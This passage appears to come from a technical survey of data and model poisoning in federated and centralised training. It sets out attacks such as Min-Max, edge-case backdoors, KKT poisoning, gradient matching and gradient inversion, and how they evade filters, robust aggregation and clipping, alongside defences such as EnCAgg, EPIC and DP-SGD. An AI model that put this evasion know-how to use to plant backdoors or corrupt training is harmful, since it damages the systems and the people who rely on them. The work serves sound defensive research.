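*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) proposed two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, that don't require knowledge of the server's aggregation rule. The malicious update is μ + γp, where μ is the mean of the honest updates and p is a unit vector in a harmful direction, such as opposite to μ. In Min-Max, the attacker chooses the largest γ that keeps the malicious update's distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates. Min-Sum instead limits the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest ones, which can't exceed the largest such sum for any honest update.

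In the five-client example, A and C are the furthest apart of the honest clients, at a squared distance of 10. Min-Max lets E send about (1.23, 1.48), which is equally far from C. A also has the largest total squared distance to the other honest clients, at 20, so Min-Sum lets E send about (1.35, 1.61). Both vectors are roughly half the honest mean of (2.5, 3), so E can slow training a little but can't reverse it. Under Min-Max, the plain mean loses about 10% of the round's progress.

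In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Min-Max and a version of *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10. They used a larger neural network than Baruch and colleagues did. There were 20 clients, and at most 2 of them sent malicious updates in any round. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 |
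| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 |

These results contradict the 2019 experiments, in which Krum did worst and the plain mean did best. This may partly be because the attacks differ despite sharing a name. Zhang and colleagues describe their version as pushing against the honest mean. The size of the step probably differs too. For 2 malicious clients out of 20, the 2019 formula gives a z of about 0.13, which would move the plain mean by little more than a hundredth of a standard deviation. A shift that small seems unlikely to cut accuracy from 82% to 37%. Comparing results across papers therefore requires knowing the direction and size of the attack's step as well as its name.

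The same two attacks left every rule above 96% on handwritten digits, so conclusions from that dataset may not carry over even to another small image benchmark.

### When clients' data differ

Non-IID data spread honest updates further apart, which loosens any limit that depends on their spread. If the four honest gradients in the five-client example kept their mean but lay twice as far from it, Min-Max would let E send an update close to zero instead of half the honest mean. At three times the original distance, E could send about −0.5 times the honest mean, and the plain mean would lose about 30% of the round's progress.

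To vary how much clients' data differ in experiments, researchers usually divide a dataset among the clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. Its concentration parameter α controls how even the shares are. At a very high α, all clients have nearly the same mix of classes, while at a low α, one client may have mostly cats and another mostly lorries.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (*GuardFed*, 2025) argue that statistical rules fail on non-IID data because natural differences between gradients hide small malicious changes. Their accuracy figures show little evidence of this. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 20 took part in each round. The attackers used a form of inner-product manipulation.

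The attack cut accuracy under plain averaging from 65.6% to 52.3% with nearly IID data (α = 5,000) and from 65.5% to 53.3% with non-IID data (α = 5). In both settings, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point under the median and under FLTrust, a defence that compares each update's direction with that of an update the server computes from trusted data.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the model's rate of correct positive predictions differed between racial groups, which accuracy alone does not show. Under the median, the attack raised this gap from 0.13 to 0.19 with IID data and from 0.19 to 0.26 with non-IID data. A different attack, which falsified the recorded race, lowered the gap to 0.14 with non-IID data, so these differences may be partly noise.

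The data in that study were also only mildly uneven. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used α = 0.5, which produces much greater differences between clients. Its tests had 100 clients, with 20 chosen at random each round. With 30% of clients malicious and plain averaging, ordinary label flipping did more damage with non-IID data on all four image datasets. The loss rose from 3.4 to 4.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 12.0 on CIFAR-100, but by less than half a point on the two simpler datasets.

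The study's own attack, which uses generated images, showed no such consistent pattern. Its damage rose from 4.6 to 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 but fell from 18.4 to 16.2 on CIFAR-100. Since plain averaging accepts every update, these comparisons measure damage, not the chance of detection. The geometric argument that non-IID data help attackers hide is sound, but testing it directly would require holding the false-alarm rate fixed and comparing detection rates as α falls.

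### Backdoors on rare inputs

Differences between clients also help an attacker who chooses a backdoor that honest data seldom contradict. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied "edge-case" inputs, which are plausible but rare in both the training and test data. In one experiment, the attacker collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them "truck", without adding any artificial mark to the images.

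Honest clients have pictures of planes, but few or none in that airline's colours, so their updates do little to weaken the backdoor. Held-out test sets seldom include such pictures either. To the server, the malicious update resembles one from an honest client with unusual data, so a rule strict enough to exclude it may exclude that client too. The attacker can make the update harder to detect by keeping the local model within a fixed distance of the global one throughout training.

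The choice of input limits the harm as well as the risk. A backdoor that works only on images of one airline's planes is less useful to an attacker than one that works on any image bearing a mark, like the one Baruch and colleagues tested. But the narrower backdoor suits an attacker who wants to cause one particular mistake.

### Updates trained on generated images

Data poisoning can also produce updates that resemble honest ones. Several recent attacks create the poisoned data with generative models, which learn to produce new images similar to their training examples.

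An earlier attack, VagueGAN, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. GANs often produce too little variety. When Sun and colleagues plotted the updates in two dimensions, VagueGAN's malicious updates lay among the honest ones but clustered much more tightly. A server could detect the attack from this unusual consistency.

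PCDM replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The attacker adds a "poisoning vector" to this process to distort the images while keeping their original labels. The vector's mean controls how far the generated images drift from real ones, and its standard deviation controls how much they vary. Because the process is random, the malicious updates also vary, and they spread out like honest ones in the two-dimensional plots.

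Sun and colleagues conclude that PCDM largely evades existing defences, but the damage was modest when few clients were malicious. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.8% with 10% malicious clients and to 84.7% with 30%. With Multi-Krum, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points at 30% malicious clients, though Multi-Krum had already lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points with no attack. With LASA, which filters each layer separately, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.8 on CIFAR-100, where it fell by 10.7 under plain averaging. The study also reports losses on 66,113 vehicle images from the VRAI dataset, so the effect isn't confined to the usual benchmarks.

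The study scores detectors by giving 60% of the weight to the detection rate and 40% to the share of honest clients left unflagged. A detector that flagged every client would score 60 out of 100, and one that flagged none would score 40. A middling score therefore doesn't show that a detector can tell malicious clients from honest ones.

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a GAN to make the model mistake one chosen class for another, such as one type of steel defect for a different type. During the GAN's training, the attacker gives the discriminator real images of the source class with the target class's label and treats these pairs as genuine. The generator then learns to produce images that look like the source class but carry the target class's label, so the attacker needs no separate step to flip labels.

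The attack success rate was on average 83.97% higher than that of three earlier attacks, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than 8.87%. The standard setting favoured the attacker, since 40% of the 20 clients were malicious and trained only on poisoned images from round 50. The three datasets, of steel defects, power-line faults and material textures, each had between 1,260 and 3,920 training images. One type of power-line fault had only 20 test images, so each image changes the success rate for that type by 5 percentage points.

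To measure stealth, Liu and colleagues reduce the models to two dimensions and take the inverse of the distance between the centres of the malicious and honest groups. A higher score means that the centres are closer. But two groups can share a centre even if one is much tighter than the other, so this measure would not detect the difference in spread that makes VagueGAN detectable.

### Defences that learn what honest updates look like

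If the natural spread of honest updates hides an attacker, a server might do better by measuring that spread directly. In *GShield*, Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) measure it during the opening rounds, when they assume no client attacks.

In each of these rounds, the server takes every client's gradient for the network's last layer and computes how closely the gradients agree in direction. It divides the clients into two groups and treats the larger, denser group as normal. It then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that group's similarity scores. In later rounds, it accepts a client with score s only if |s − μ|/σ is below a threshold.

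The tests had 50 clients, half of them active in each round, with non-IID data (α = 0.5). Between 5% and 25% of clients were malicious and relabelled one class as another. On CIC-Darknet2020, a network traffic dataset, with five safe rounds and 25% malicious clients, the model correctly classified 76.8% of examples from the attacked class under GShield, but fewer than 1% under Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and a clustering defence called FLAME. The gap was much smaller on images. For handwritten digits, the figures were 97.9% with GShield and 85–87% with the other defences.

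Some of the comparisons look noisy. On the network traffic, the figure for Krum was 36% with 5% malicious clients, 60% with 10% and 30% with 15%, although more attackers should not help the defender.

GShield also depends heavily on having no attackers in the opening rounds. An attacker present then could help define what counts as normal, and an honest minority with unusual data could fall outside the larger group. Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested only label flipping, which isn't designed to imitate the similarity scores of honest updates. An attacker who controls the update could put the harmful changes in earlier layers, which the server doesn't check.

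EnCAgg replaces the clean opening rounds with a few clients the server knows to be honest. In each round, the server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and projects every update onto them. The distance between two of the known honest clients sets a radius, and the server groups updates that lie within that radius of one another. It keeps the group nearest the known clients. A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of that group. These points can connect the group to honest updates that lie slightly apart from it. The server groups the updates again and averages only the real ones that remain.

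The projection is good at catching *A Little Is Enough*. In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, a shift of 0.5 in every coordinate would move an update by 500 along a single direction in which honest updates vary by only about 1. When several clients share the shift, that direction becomes one of those with the greatest variation, so the projection clearly separates these clients from the honest ones.

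The results fit this reasoning. On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, EnCAgg's accuracy was 81.0% under *A Little Is Enough* and 80.6% under Min-Max, compared with 81.6% without an attack. With 60% malicious clients (up to 12 of the 20), its accuracy stayed above 80%, while the four rules in the earlier table fell below 18%. Those rules rely on an honest majority, so their failure is unsurprising, and many operators may never face an attacker who controls that many clients.

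Zhang and colleagues also tested 50 clients on the smaller version of the MIND news recommendation dataset, which has 65,238 articles. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks an article the user clicked above one the user ignored. With 10% malicious clients, *A Little Is Enough* reduced AUC from 0.652 to 0.515 under plain averaging, close to random ranking, but EnCAgg kept it at 0.651. In a separate test on the same data, removing EnCAgg's network for generating artificial points lowered AUC by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the projection and the known honest clients probably account for most of the protection.

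An attacker who knows about the projection can place the harmful changes in the directions it discards. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack, and EnCAgg kept 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. But the attack was weak even without a defence, since plain averaging kept 95.5% and 73.1% in the same two settings.

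## Experiments on poisoned data that pass filters on examples and their gradients

An attacker who controls only training data can't set gradients directly and has to find examples that produce harmful ones. Most filters on examples, their losses or their gradients discard whatever looks most unusual, so the attacker's examples must also look ordinary on the measure the filter uses.

### Filters that caught early attacks

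Early attacks on linear classifiers searched for the most damaging points and ignored detection. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. A mislabelled point far from the boundary between the classes has a large loss and changes the weights a lot, so a search for damage alone moves points outwards. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an artificial example with two features. The attacker could place one point anywhere inside a square, and the search moved it to the square's edge, far from the genuine points of its class.

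The defence uses trusted examples to decide what counts as normal. It gives each trusted example an anomaly score, for example the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, and sets a threshold for each class at a percentile of those scores, such as the 99th. It then discards any new example that scores above the threshold for its class.

On Spambase, a collection of emails, poison equal to 20% of the training set raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5% without a filter. With the nearest-neighbour filter, the error was 11.4% with or without the poison, which suggests that the filter caught every point that would have raised the error. The task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s was harder to protect. The same amount of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter, with its threshold at the 90th percentile, brought it down to 7.9%.

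But the defender had as many trusted examples as training examples, 200 of each for the emails and 800 of each for the digits. Such a defender could ignore the untrusted data and train on the trusted examples alone, with about the same error as if there had been no attack. The poison was easy to spot in this experiment, but the result doesn't show how well the filter works when trusted data are scarce.

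Paudice and colleagues also found that the filter was much less effective against simple label flipping. Flipped examples are real examples with changed labels, so their features stay within the normal range. They did less damage than the optimised poison to an unprotected model, but more once the filter was in place.

### Poison designed to pass five filters

Poisoning attacks that are harder to detect usually do less damage, as the work on detectability penalties showed. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) measures how much damage remains when the attacker designs the poison to pass several filters. The attacker sees the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and adds poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender discards the most unusual 5% of each class and trains a linear classifier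 on the rest. A filter that ranked the poisoned points as the most unusual could therefore remove all or nearly all of them.

| Filter | Discards points that | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | lie far from the centre of their class | The attacker keeps within a distance limit |
| Slab | lie far from that centre along the line joining the two class centres | The attacker keeps within a limit along that line |
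| Loss | fit badly with a model trained on all the data | Clustering, or a limit on the loss |
| Subspace | lie outside the main directions in which the data vary | Clustering |
| Nearest neighbours | lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Clustering |

Clustering means placing the poisoned points close together. Six near-identical points pass the nearest-neighbour filter wherever they lie, because each has five others beside it. Clustering also makes the model fit the poisoned points more closely, which lowers their loss, and it can pull one of the data's main directions towards them. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering need not weaken the attack. For two common linear classifiers, and for filters whose accepted region is convex, two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set could. The attacker can add a little noise to each copy so that a search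 for duplicates finds nothing.

Clustering poisoned points doesn't work against filters based on class centres, because a small amount of poison hardly moves a centre. If 30 poisoned points join 1,000 honest ones, all at the maximum accepted distance from the centre and in the same direction, the centre moves by only about 3% of that distance. But because the centre is stable, the attacker can calculate the accepted region from clean data in advance and treat it as a constraint on where to place the poison.

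### Three ways to find the points

The attacker must then find the most damaging points in the accepted region. As in the regression attack with adjustable stealth, this two-level problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Koh and colleagues tried three approximations.

The influence attack starts with two poisoned points and estimates how moving each one slightly would change the trained model and its test loss. It moves the points in the direction that raises the loss, returns any that the filter would reject to the nearest position it would accept, and repeats. The attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on Enron, a dataset with 4,137 training emails.

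The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions in optimisation, begins by choosing the bad model that the attacker wants. To find one, the attacker trains on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test examples that a clean model already handles poorly. The resulting parameters, called decoy parameters, fit the clean training data fairly well but make many mistakes on the test data. The attacker then looks for accepted points that would make training settle there. Leaving aside regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the condition is:

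Σ ∇ℓ(clean examples; θ_decoy) + Σ ∇ℓ(poisoned examples; θ_decoy) = 0

The gradients of the poison must cancel those of the clean data. With 3% poison, the mean of the poisoned gradients has to be about 33 times as long as the mean of the clean ones. The poison is less conspicuous than this ratio suggests, because individual clean gradients point in many directions and largely cancel out, so each may be far longer than their mean. The KKT attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds.

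The min-max attack adds poisoned points one at a time. Each is an accepted point with very high loss under the current model but low loss under the decoy model. Training on these points pushes the model towards the decoy, and once the model reaches it, the poison's loss is too low for the loss filter to flag.

On Enron, where the error without an attack was about 3%, the influence attack raised it to 18.3%, the KKT attack to 22.5% and the min-max attack to 23.7%. On IMDB, a set of film reviews classified as positive or negative, error rose from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately, and these figures show the error under the filter that best resisted each attack. Both forms of concealment helped the attacks raise the error. Without clustering, the influence attack could not push it above 11% under the loss and subspace filters, and the min-max attack reached only 10% under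 the loss filter when it did not use the decoy parameters.

The attacks' success also depended on what the attacker knew. When the attacker could not see the test data, the three attacks reached 10.9%, 16.5% and 19.0% on Enron. If the defender trained with a different loss function or stopped after one pass through the data, the loss filter removed much of the damage, but the other four filters still failed. An attacker who guesses the model wrongly also misjudges which points it will fit.

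The attacks were also weaker on some datasets, including one for telling 1s from 7s. Koh and colleagues suspect that Enron and IMDB are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but they leave the question open. Label flipping, which had passed the earlier filter well, did much less damage than the attacks Koh and colleagues designed.

### Why linear models limit the result

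Linear classifiers of this kind have a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss surface, so training always heads for the same lowest point. The attacker can therefore predict the model that a given set of poison will produce. The proof that two points are enough also depends on convexity.

A neural network's loss surface has many low points, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the examples, so poison that works with one random seed may fail with another. Koh and colleagues note that an attacker could still apply versions of their methods to neural networks, but they had no evidence that the attacks would remain effective.

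They also report test error, not the share of poisoned points that each filter removed, so the results show that the filters failed to protect the model but don't give a detection rate. An operator with a clean test set would notice an error of 24%. An attack that changes the model's answer for only one input avoids being noticed this way.

### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, tested a targeted attack of this kind on neural networks. In their example, an attacker wants a security system that classifies images of luggage to label one particular bag as safe. The attacker can't add a picture of that bag with the false label, because a person checks the training data. Instead, the attacker slightly alters some images of safe bags and leaves their correct labels unchanged.

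The altered images have to affect training as the mislabelled target would. Let g be the gradient that the target image would produce with the false label. The attacker adjusts the images to minimise:

B = 1 − cos(g, Σ ∇L(altered images))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If B is close to 0, a training step that lowers the loss on the altered images also pushes the model towards the false label for the target.

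Only the sum of the altered images' gradients has to match g. Suppose g = (3, 1) and two altered images have gradients (1, 2) and (2, −1). Each gradient is 45 degrees from g, and the two are at right angles to each other, but they add up to g. A defender doesn't know g, and even a filter that compared each image's gradient with g would find only a loose resemblance.

To make the poison, the attacker takes a network trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. The attacker then selects images from the class they want the network to assign to the target, adds small random changes to them, and refines those changes over 250 steps without altering any pixel by more than a set amount. The attacker repeats this process from eight different random starts and keeps the best result. The attacker knows the design of the victim's network but not its starting parameters or the order of the training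 data.

Data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting, cropping and flipping images during training, can weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, augmentation by the victim cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied the same random changes while making the poison, the success rate rose to 91.25%.

The attacker matches gradients at one fixed set of parameters, but the victim's parameters change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss on the false label keeps falling if the training gradient always points at least partly in the same direction as the target's and the steps are small enough. The proof assumes that this alignment lasts, which the attacker can't guarantee. In their measurements, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. With clean data it became negative, so ordinary training pushed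 the model away from the false label.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a standard image network. With a limit of 8, it succeeded 45% of the time, while four earlier attacks on the same benchmark never succeeded against that network. The success rate fell to 8% against VGG11, a network of a different design, but rose to 35% when the attacker made the poison using a mixture of designs.

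The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Altering 0.05% of them, with pixel values changed by up to 8, fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of cases. Geiping and colleagues generally used ten targets and trained one ImageNet model for each, so the 80% is probably eight successes out of ten, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. They allowed larger pixel changes against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose network they could not inspect. The false label was the model's top guess in only one of five runs, but it was among the top five guesses in all of them.

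The most useful result on stealth comes from a test of an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with 4% of the data poisoned. When the filter discarded 10% of the images it examined, it removed on average 248 poisoned and 252 clean ones. These totals are consistent with a filter applied to one class of 5,000 images, 2,000 of them poisoned, which would give a detection rate of 12.4% and a false-alarm rate of 8.4%. Discarding 500 images from such a class at random would remove about 200 poisoned ones, so the filter was only slightly better than chance. At a stricter setting, it caught about 23% of the poisoned images and wrongly discarded about 18% of the clean ones.

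### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

A filter that looks at gradients might do better, since poisoned examples affect training through their gradients. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) first searched 500 poisoned images from a gradient-matching attack for the smallest group that could make the attack succeed on its own. The group contained only about 40 images (8%), because small pixel changes can't bring most images' gradients close enough to the target's.

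The few effective poisoned images can be detected during training because their gradients become nearly isolated. Each starts from a different clean image, and its gradient moves towards the target's along a different path. After the first few epochs, before the model has learned to misclassify the target, these gradients therefore differ both from those of their labelled class and from one another.

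The resulting defence, EPIC, looks for these isolated examples. At intervals during training, it chooses a set of representative examples from each class, called medoids, so that every example in the class has a medoid with a similar gradient. It then assigns each example to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid that has no other example assigned to it. An isolated example tends to become a medoid because no other medoid would represent it well, and then no other example is assigned to it.

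Yang and colleagues tried two simpler rules, dropping the images with the highest loss or those with the lowest confidence. Both removed more clean data and missed many effective poisons. The effective poisons could lie well inside a class or near the boundary at different points in training.

They report that EPIC made gradient matching and two other targeted attacks ineffective with only a slight loss of accuracy, and ran 6.9 times faster than the best earlier defence. They also prove that training on the remaining large groups proceeds much as it would on all the data. However, the proof gives little assurance about rare clean examples, which may also be isolated. Robust aggregation rules have the same weakness, and average accuracy may not reveal it.

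The main attacks in these tests all predate EPIC, so they were not designed to evade it. An attacker could try to evade it with the same clustering that defeated the nearest-neighbour filter. If several altered images had nearly the same gradient, they would share a medoid and stay in the data. The tight limit on pixel changes makes this difficult when the victim trains a network from scratch.

Evading the filter may be easier in transfer learning, where the victim retrains only the last layer of an existing network. The attacker then has far fewer gradient entries to match. Yang and colleagues also found that about 90% of the poisoned images were effective in this setting, which would give an attacker more chance of grouping them. They still report that their defence worked against Bullseye Polytope, an attack designed for transfer learning.

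### Filters on internal representations

Backdoors that rely on a mark have a different weakness, because the attacker usually puts the same mark on many training images. The inner layers of a neural network turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, which the last layer uses to choose a class. If the network has learned to react to the mark, the representations of marked images tend to shift in a similar way. Activation clustering looks for a separate group of representations within each class. Spectral filtering finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and discards the examples furthest out along it, much as SEVER does with gradients.

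Suppose a class has 5,000 images, 5% of them marked. Each representation has 500 entries that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the mark shifts the representation by a distance of 10. The variance along the shift is then 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 5.75. Without the mark, the most variable direction would have a variance of only about 1.7, so the filter finds the right direction, and the marked images lie about ten standard deviations from the others along it.

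If the mark shifts the representation by only 2, the variance along that direction is 1.19. Many other directions have higher variance by chance, so the filter tests the wrong direction. The 250 marked images still share the shift, but a defender who doesn't know its direction can't use it.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), finds a similar pattern in published work. Spectral and activation filters work against many attacks that add a visible patch and a false label. Older tools work less well when the attacker generates a different trigger for each image, so that the marked images have less in common.

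Other attackers try to remove the separation directly. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) cites several attacks since 2020 that hide in the model's representations as well as in the image. An attacker who trains and distributes the model can penalise any separation during training, but one who controls only some of the data must use indirect methods, such as including marked images with their correct labels so that the network learns a weaker link between the mark and the false class.

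If an attacker passes a spectral filter by reducing the shift in representation that the mark causes, the backdoor might become easier to find with a defence that Iwahana and colleagues propose. This defence examines the finished model rather than the training data. For each class, it calculates the smallest single shift in representation that would move every image in a small clean set into that class. A backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach, so an unusually small shift identifies the class that the attacker chose. For the mark's smaller shift to help this defence, the mark would have to shift most images in roughly the same way.

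### Turning malicious gradients into images

Gradient matching and backdoors make a model fail on selected inputs. Until recently, it was unclear whether poisoned data could make a neural network useless on all inputs, as malicious gradients can. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, say that earlier data poisoning had only slightly reduced the accuracy of neural networks, except for one attack that needed at least 80% of the data and still did less harm than malicious gradients.

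Bouaziz and colleagues adapt a method that an eavesdropper can use to reconstruct private images from shared gradients. They start with a malicious gradient, such as one that would reverse the next training step, and search for images and labels that produce a gradient close to it. Unlike the eavesdropper, whose gradient came from a real image, the poisoner cannot be sure that any valid image would produce the gradient the attack calls for.

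The search still found poisoned images that reduced networks trained on CIFAR-10 to random guessing, with as little as 1% of the data poisoned. The experiments covered two training algorithms, and the attack could also succeed when the defender used a robust aggregation rule designed to stop malicious gradients. Data poisoning was less effective overall than sending the malicious gradients directly, so the need to use valid images limited the attacker.

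These results depend on unusually close access to training. The attacker knows the model's current parameters and the defender's formula for combining gradients, and can add new poison at every step. The attacker doesn't see the clean examples in the current batch but has other data from the same source. Someone who plants images on the web before training starts has none of this access. Bouaziz and colleagues chose these conditions because studies of malicious updates usually grant them, and a fair comparison requires giving both kinds of attacker the same access. The nearest realistic case is online learning.

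The attack is not especially stealthy either. Poisoned images must have valid pixel values and labels, but they need not look like natural photographs or match their labels, so a person who checked them might notice. The operator would also see accuracy collapse. When there is little poison, its gradients may be conspicuous. To reverse the average gradient of a batch with 99 clean examples and one poisoned one, the poisoned example's gradient would have to be 199 times as long as the average clean gradient and point the opposite way. An attacker can do damage more slowly with shorter gradients, but could do much less damage if a defender limited the length of each example's gradient.

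## Experiments on defences that clip, add noise to or mask gradients

Some defences limit the influence of every gradient without trying to identify the malicious ones. They flag nothing, so they have no detection rate or false-alarm rate. An attack evades them if enough of its harmful influence remains to change the finished model. The useful measures are therefore the attack's success with and without the defence, and how much the defence reduces the model's accuracy.

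### Gradient shaping

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) looked for a property common to all data poisoning. They trained models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with two kinds of poison. In the first, they overlaid coats on dresses and kept the label "dress". In the second, they created a backdoor by adding a white square to the corner of an image and labelling it "coat". They compared the average gradient of the poisoned examples with that of the clean ones.

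The poisoned gradients were larger than the clean ones. The difference was greatest when the poison was added while retraining a finished model, which already fitted the clean examples and so produced small gradients for them. The gradients of the overlaid images also pointed against the clean ones. The backdoor's gradients were large at first but shrank as the model learned to react to the square, and by the end they no longer opposed the clean gradients.

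Comparing average gradients can exaggerate the difference in length between poisoned and clean gradients. If 100 clean gradients of length 1 point in random directions, their average has a length of only about 0.1, whereas the average of 100 poisoned gradients of the same length that point in similar directions stays close to 1. The averages can therefore differ tenfold in length even when the individual gradients, which are what clipping acts on, are equally long.

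Hong and colleagues use the term gradient shaping for any defence that reduces these differences in length and direction. They tested it with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method developed to protect the privacy of training data. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g(i) of each example separately.
2. Clip it by multiplying it by min(1, C/|g(i)|), so that its length is at most C.
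3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to each coordinate, and divide by the batch size.

Strong privacy requires a lot of noise. Hong and colleagues instead looked for values of C and σ that protected against poisoning with little loss of accuracy, even if those values gave no meaningful privacy.

The first tests used untargeted attacks on a linear model that distinguished dresses from coats. When the attacker added 40 randomly mislabelled examples for every 100 clean ones, the model lost 2.8% of its accuracy. Clipping gradients at C = 4 cut this loss to 1.1%, and adding noise increased the loss again.

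A stronger attack, which Steinhardt and others had designed for linear models, defeated the defence. It reduced the model's accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with clipping at C = 2. Looser clipping and added noise did not help either. The poison consisted of 3,970 copies of a single coat image and 350 dress images of two types. Clipping limits the size of each copy's gradient but not the number of copies, so 3,970 identical gradients of length 2 still add up to a length of 7,940, while clean gradients partly cancel one another.

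Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a search for duplicates would find the copies. But the work on poison that passes five filters showed that an attacker can add a little noise to each copy, so the weakness may matter outside this experiment.

DP-SGD did better against a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example. The attacker slightly altered a correctly labelled example so that the model's internal representation of it resembled its representation of the target, then added it to the data for retraining. The attack counted as successful if the model misclassified the target after any of 50 passes through the data. The table gives results for Purchase-100, a set of shopping records sorted into 100 types of customer, and for CIFAR-10.

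| Attack and model | Success without DP-SGD | Success with DP-SGD | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poison, purchases, linear model | 46.6% | 9.3% (clipping only) | under 10% |
| One poison, CIFAR-10, neural network | 50.0% | 21.0% (clipping only) | 48% |
| One poison, CIFAR-10, neural network | 50.0% | 21.2% (clipping and noise) | 15% |
| Several poisons, purchases, linear model | 100% | over 94% (clipping only) | about 1% |
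| Several poisons, purchases, linear model | 100% | 7.1% (clipping and noise) | 75% |

In the attack with several poisons, tighter clipping raised the average number needed from 1.08 at C = 8 to 5.43 at C = 0.1, but an attacker who can plant one example can probably plant five. Noise stopped most of these attacks only at a level that made the model nearly useless.

### How small gradients get through

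Clipping has no effect on a gradient shorter than C, and an attacker can often divide a long gradient into several short ones. In the earlier example of gradient matching, two altered images with gradients of (1, 2) and (2, −1) reproduced a target gradient of (3, 1). Clipping at C = 2.5 would shorten the gradient of the mislabelled target, which has a length of about 3.2. It would not change the gradients of the altered images, which each have a length of about 2.2, so together they would still push the model by (3, 1).

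Adding noise is similarly weak against a poisoned gradient that always points the same way. The noise changes direction at every step, so over 100 steps it adds up to only about 10 times its size in one step, while the poisoned gradient adds up to 100 times its size. Accumulative poisoning likewise spreads its preparation over many steps, each of which can stay within the clipping bound.

If poisoned gradients don't oppose the clean ones, their direction is of little use to the defender. In the Fashion-MNIST test, the backdoor gradients ended up roughly at right angles to the clean gradients, so a model could learn from both. Hong and colleagues didn't test DP-SGD against that backdoor.

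They suggest, but did not test, scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass, because fixed noise swamps clean gradients once these become small.

### Clipping whole updates

A federated server can clip each client's update, though not each example's gradient, and add noise to the average. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST with IID data and 10% of clients malicious. Honest updates had a length of about 6. The server clipped all updates to a length of at most 4 and added weak noise, but the backdoor still worked on every marked image. The malicious clients knew the bound and trained within it, so keeping their updates no longer than the honest ones did little to weaken the attack.

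*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the protection from clipping depends on the attacker's effort. Its CIFAR-10 experiments simulated 10,000 devices, 100 of which took part in each round, and the attacker tried to make the model mislabel 500 chosen test images. When 1% of devices were malicious and used a simple attack, tightening the clipping bound from 10 to 5 cut the attacker's success from 100% to 13.6%. When 2% were malicious and all sent the same update, optimised to stay within the bound, success under a bound of 5 was 100%.

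A fixed bound also becomes looser as training goes on. Servers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which shrinks honest updates almost to zero, while the attacker can still send an update of the maximum length allowed. Panda and colleagues estimate that the attacker's update can then be hundreds of times longer than the honest ones. They propose lowering the bound in step with the learning rate. Combining this with the trimmed mean reduced the attacker's success from 100% to 81.4%.

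### Masks based on agreement or size

A mask can remove a harmful coordinate from an update of ordinary length. One kind of mask compares the signs of the clients' values in each coordinate. A step in a given direction probably helps most clients if most of their values have that sign, but it may help only a few, possibly including malicious ones, if the signs are mixed.

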